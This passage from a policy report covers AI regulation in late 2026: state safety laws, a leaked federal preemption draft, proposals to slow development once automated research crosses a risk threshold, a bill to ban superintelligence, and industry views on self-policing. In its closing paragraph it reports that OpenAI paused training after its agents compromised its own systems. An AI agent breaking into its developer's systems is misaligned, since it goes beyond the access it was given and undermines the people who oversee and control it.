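States have moved faster. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill that would override significant parts of state law.

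Fist and colleagues propose defining in advance the threshold at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Anthropic's experience shows that such a threshold needs an agreed measurement and a definite action once it is crossed. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate quoted by thezvi, objects that the company's current safety policy no longer commits it to slow or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about risk.

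**Conditional slowing.** If research passed such a threshold, Fist and colleagues would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. Specifying where the compute should go would address the problem shown in OpenAI's figures. Fist and colleagues aren't certain the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, and they want to avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

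In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a voluntary slowdown, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic has committed to hosting outside evaluators, but thezvi interprets its filing to mean that it won't slow down alone.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, but it hasn't become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The effect of such a ban would depend on how it defined recursive self-improvement. A broad definition would cover the coding agents that companies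 use every day, while one limited to full autonomy would affect no system that a company has publicly shown. Regulators might also struggle to tell when a company had reached full autonomy.

President Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" in September and rejected new regulation, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace development safely on their own, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg favoured independent evaluators. In November, ETV Bharat reported that the Trump administration was still encouraging companies to police themselves.

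Opponents of regulation can point out that the size of any future acceleration is uncertain and that badly designed rules could concentrate power in a few companies, a risk that Fist and colleagues also take seriously. The training pauses at OpenAI and the delay at Anthropic show that companies sometimes slow down without being legally required to. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had compromised its own systems, and companies that fear losing to rivals have a strong reason to keep any pause short.
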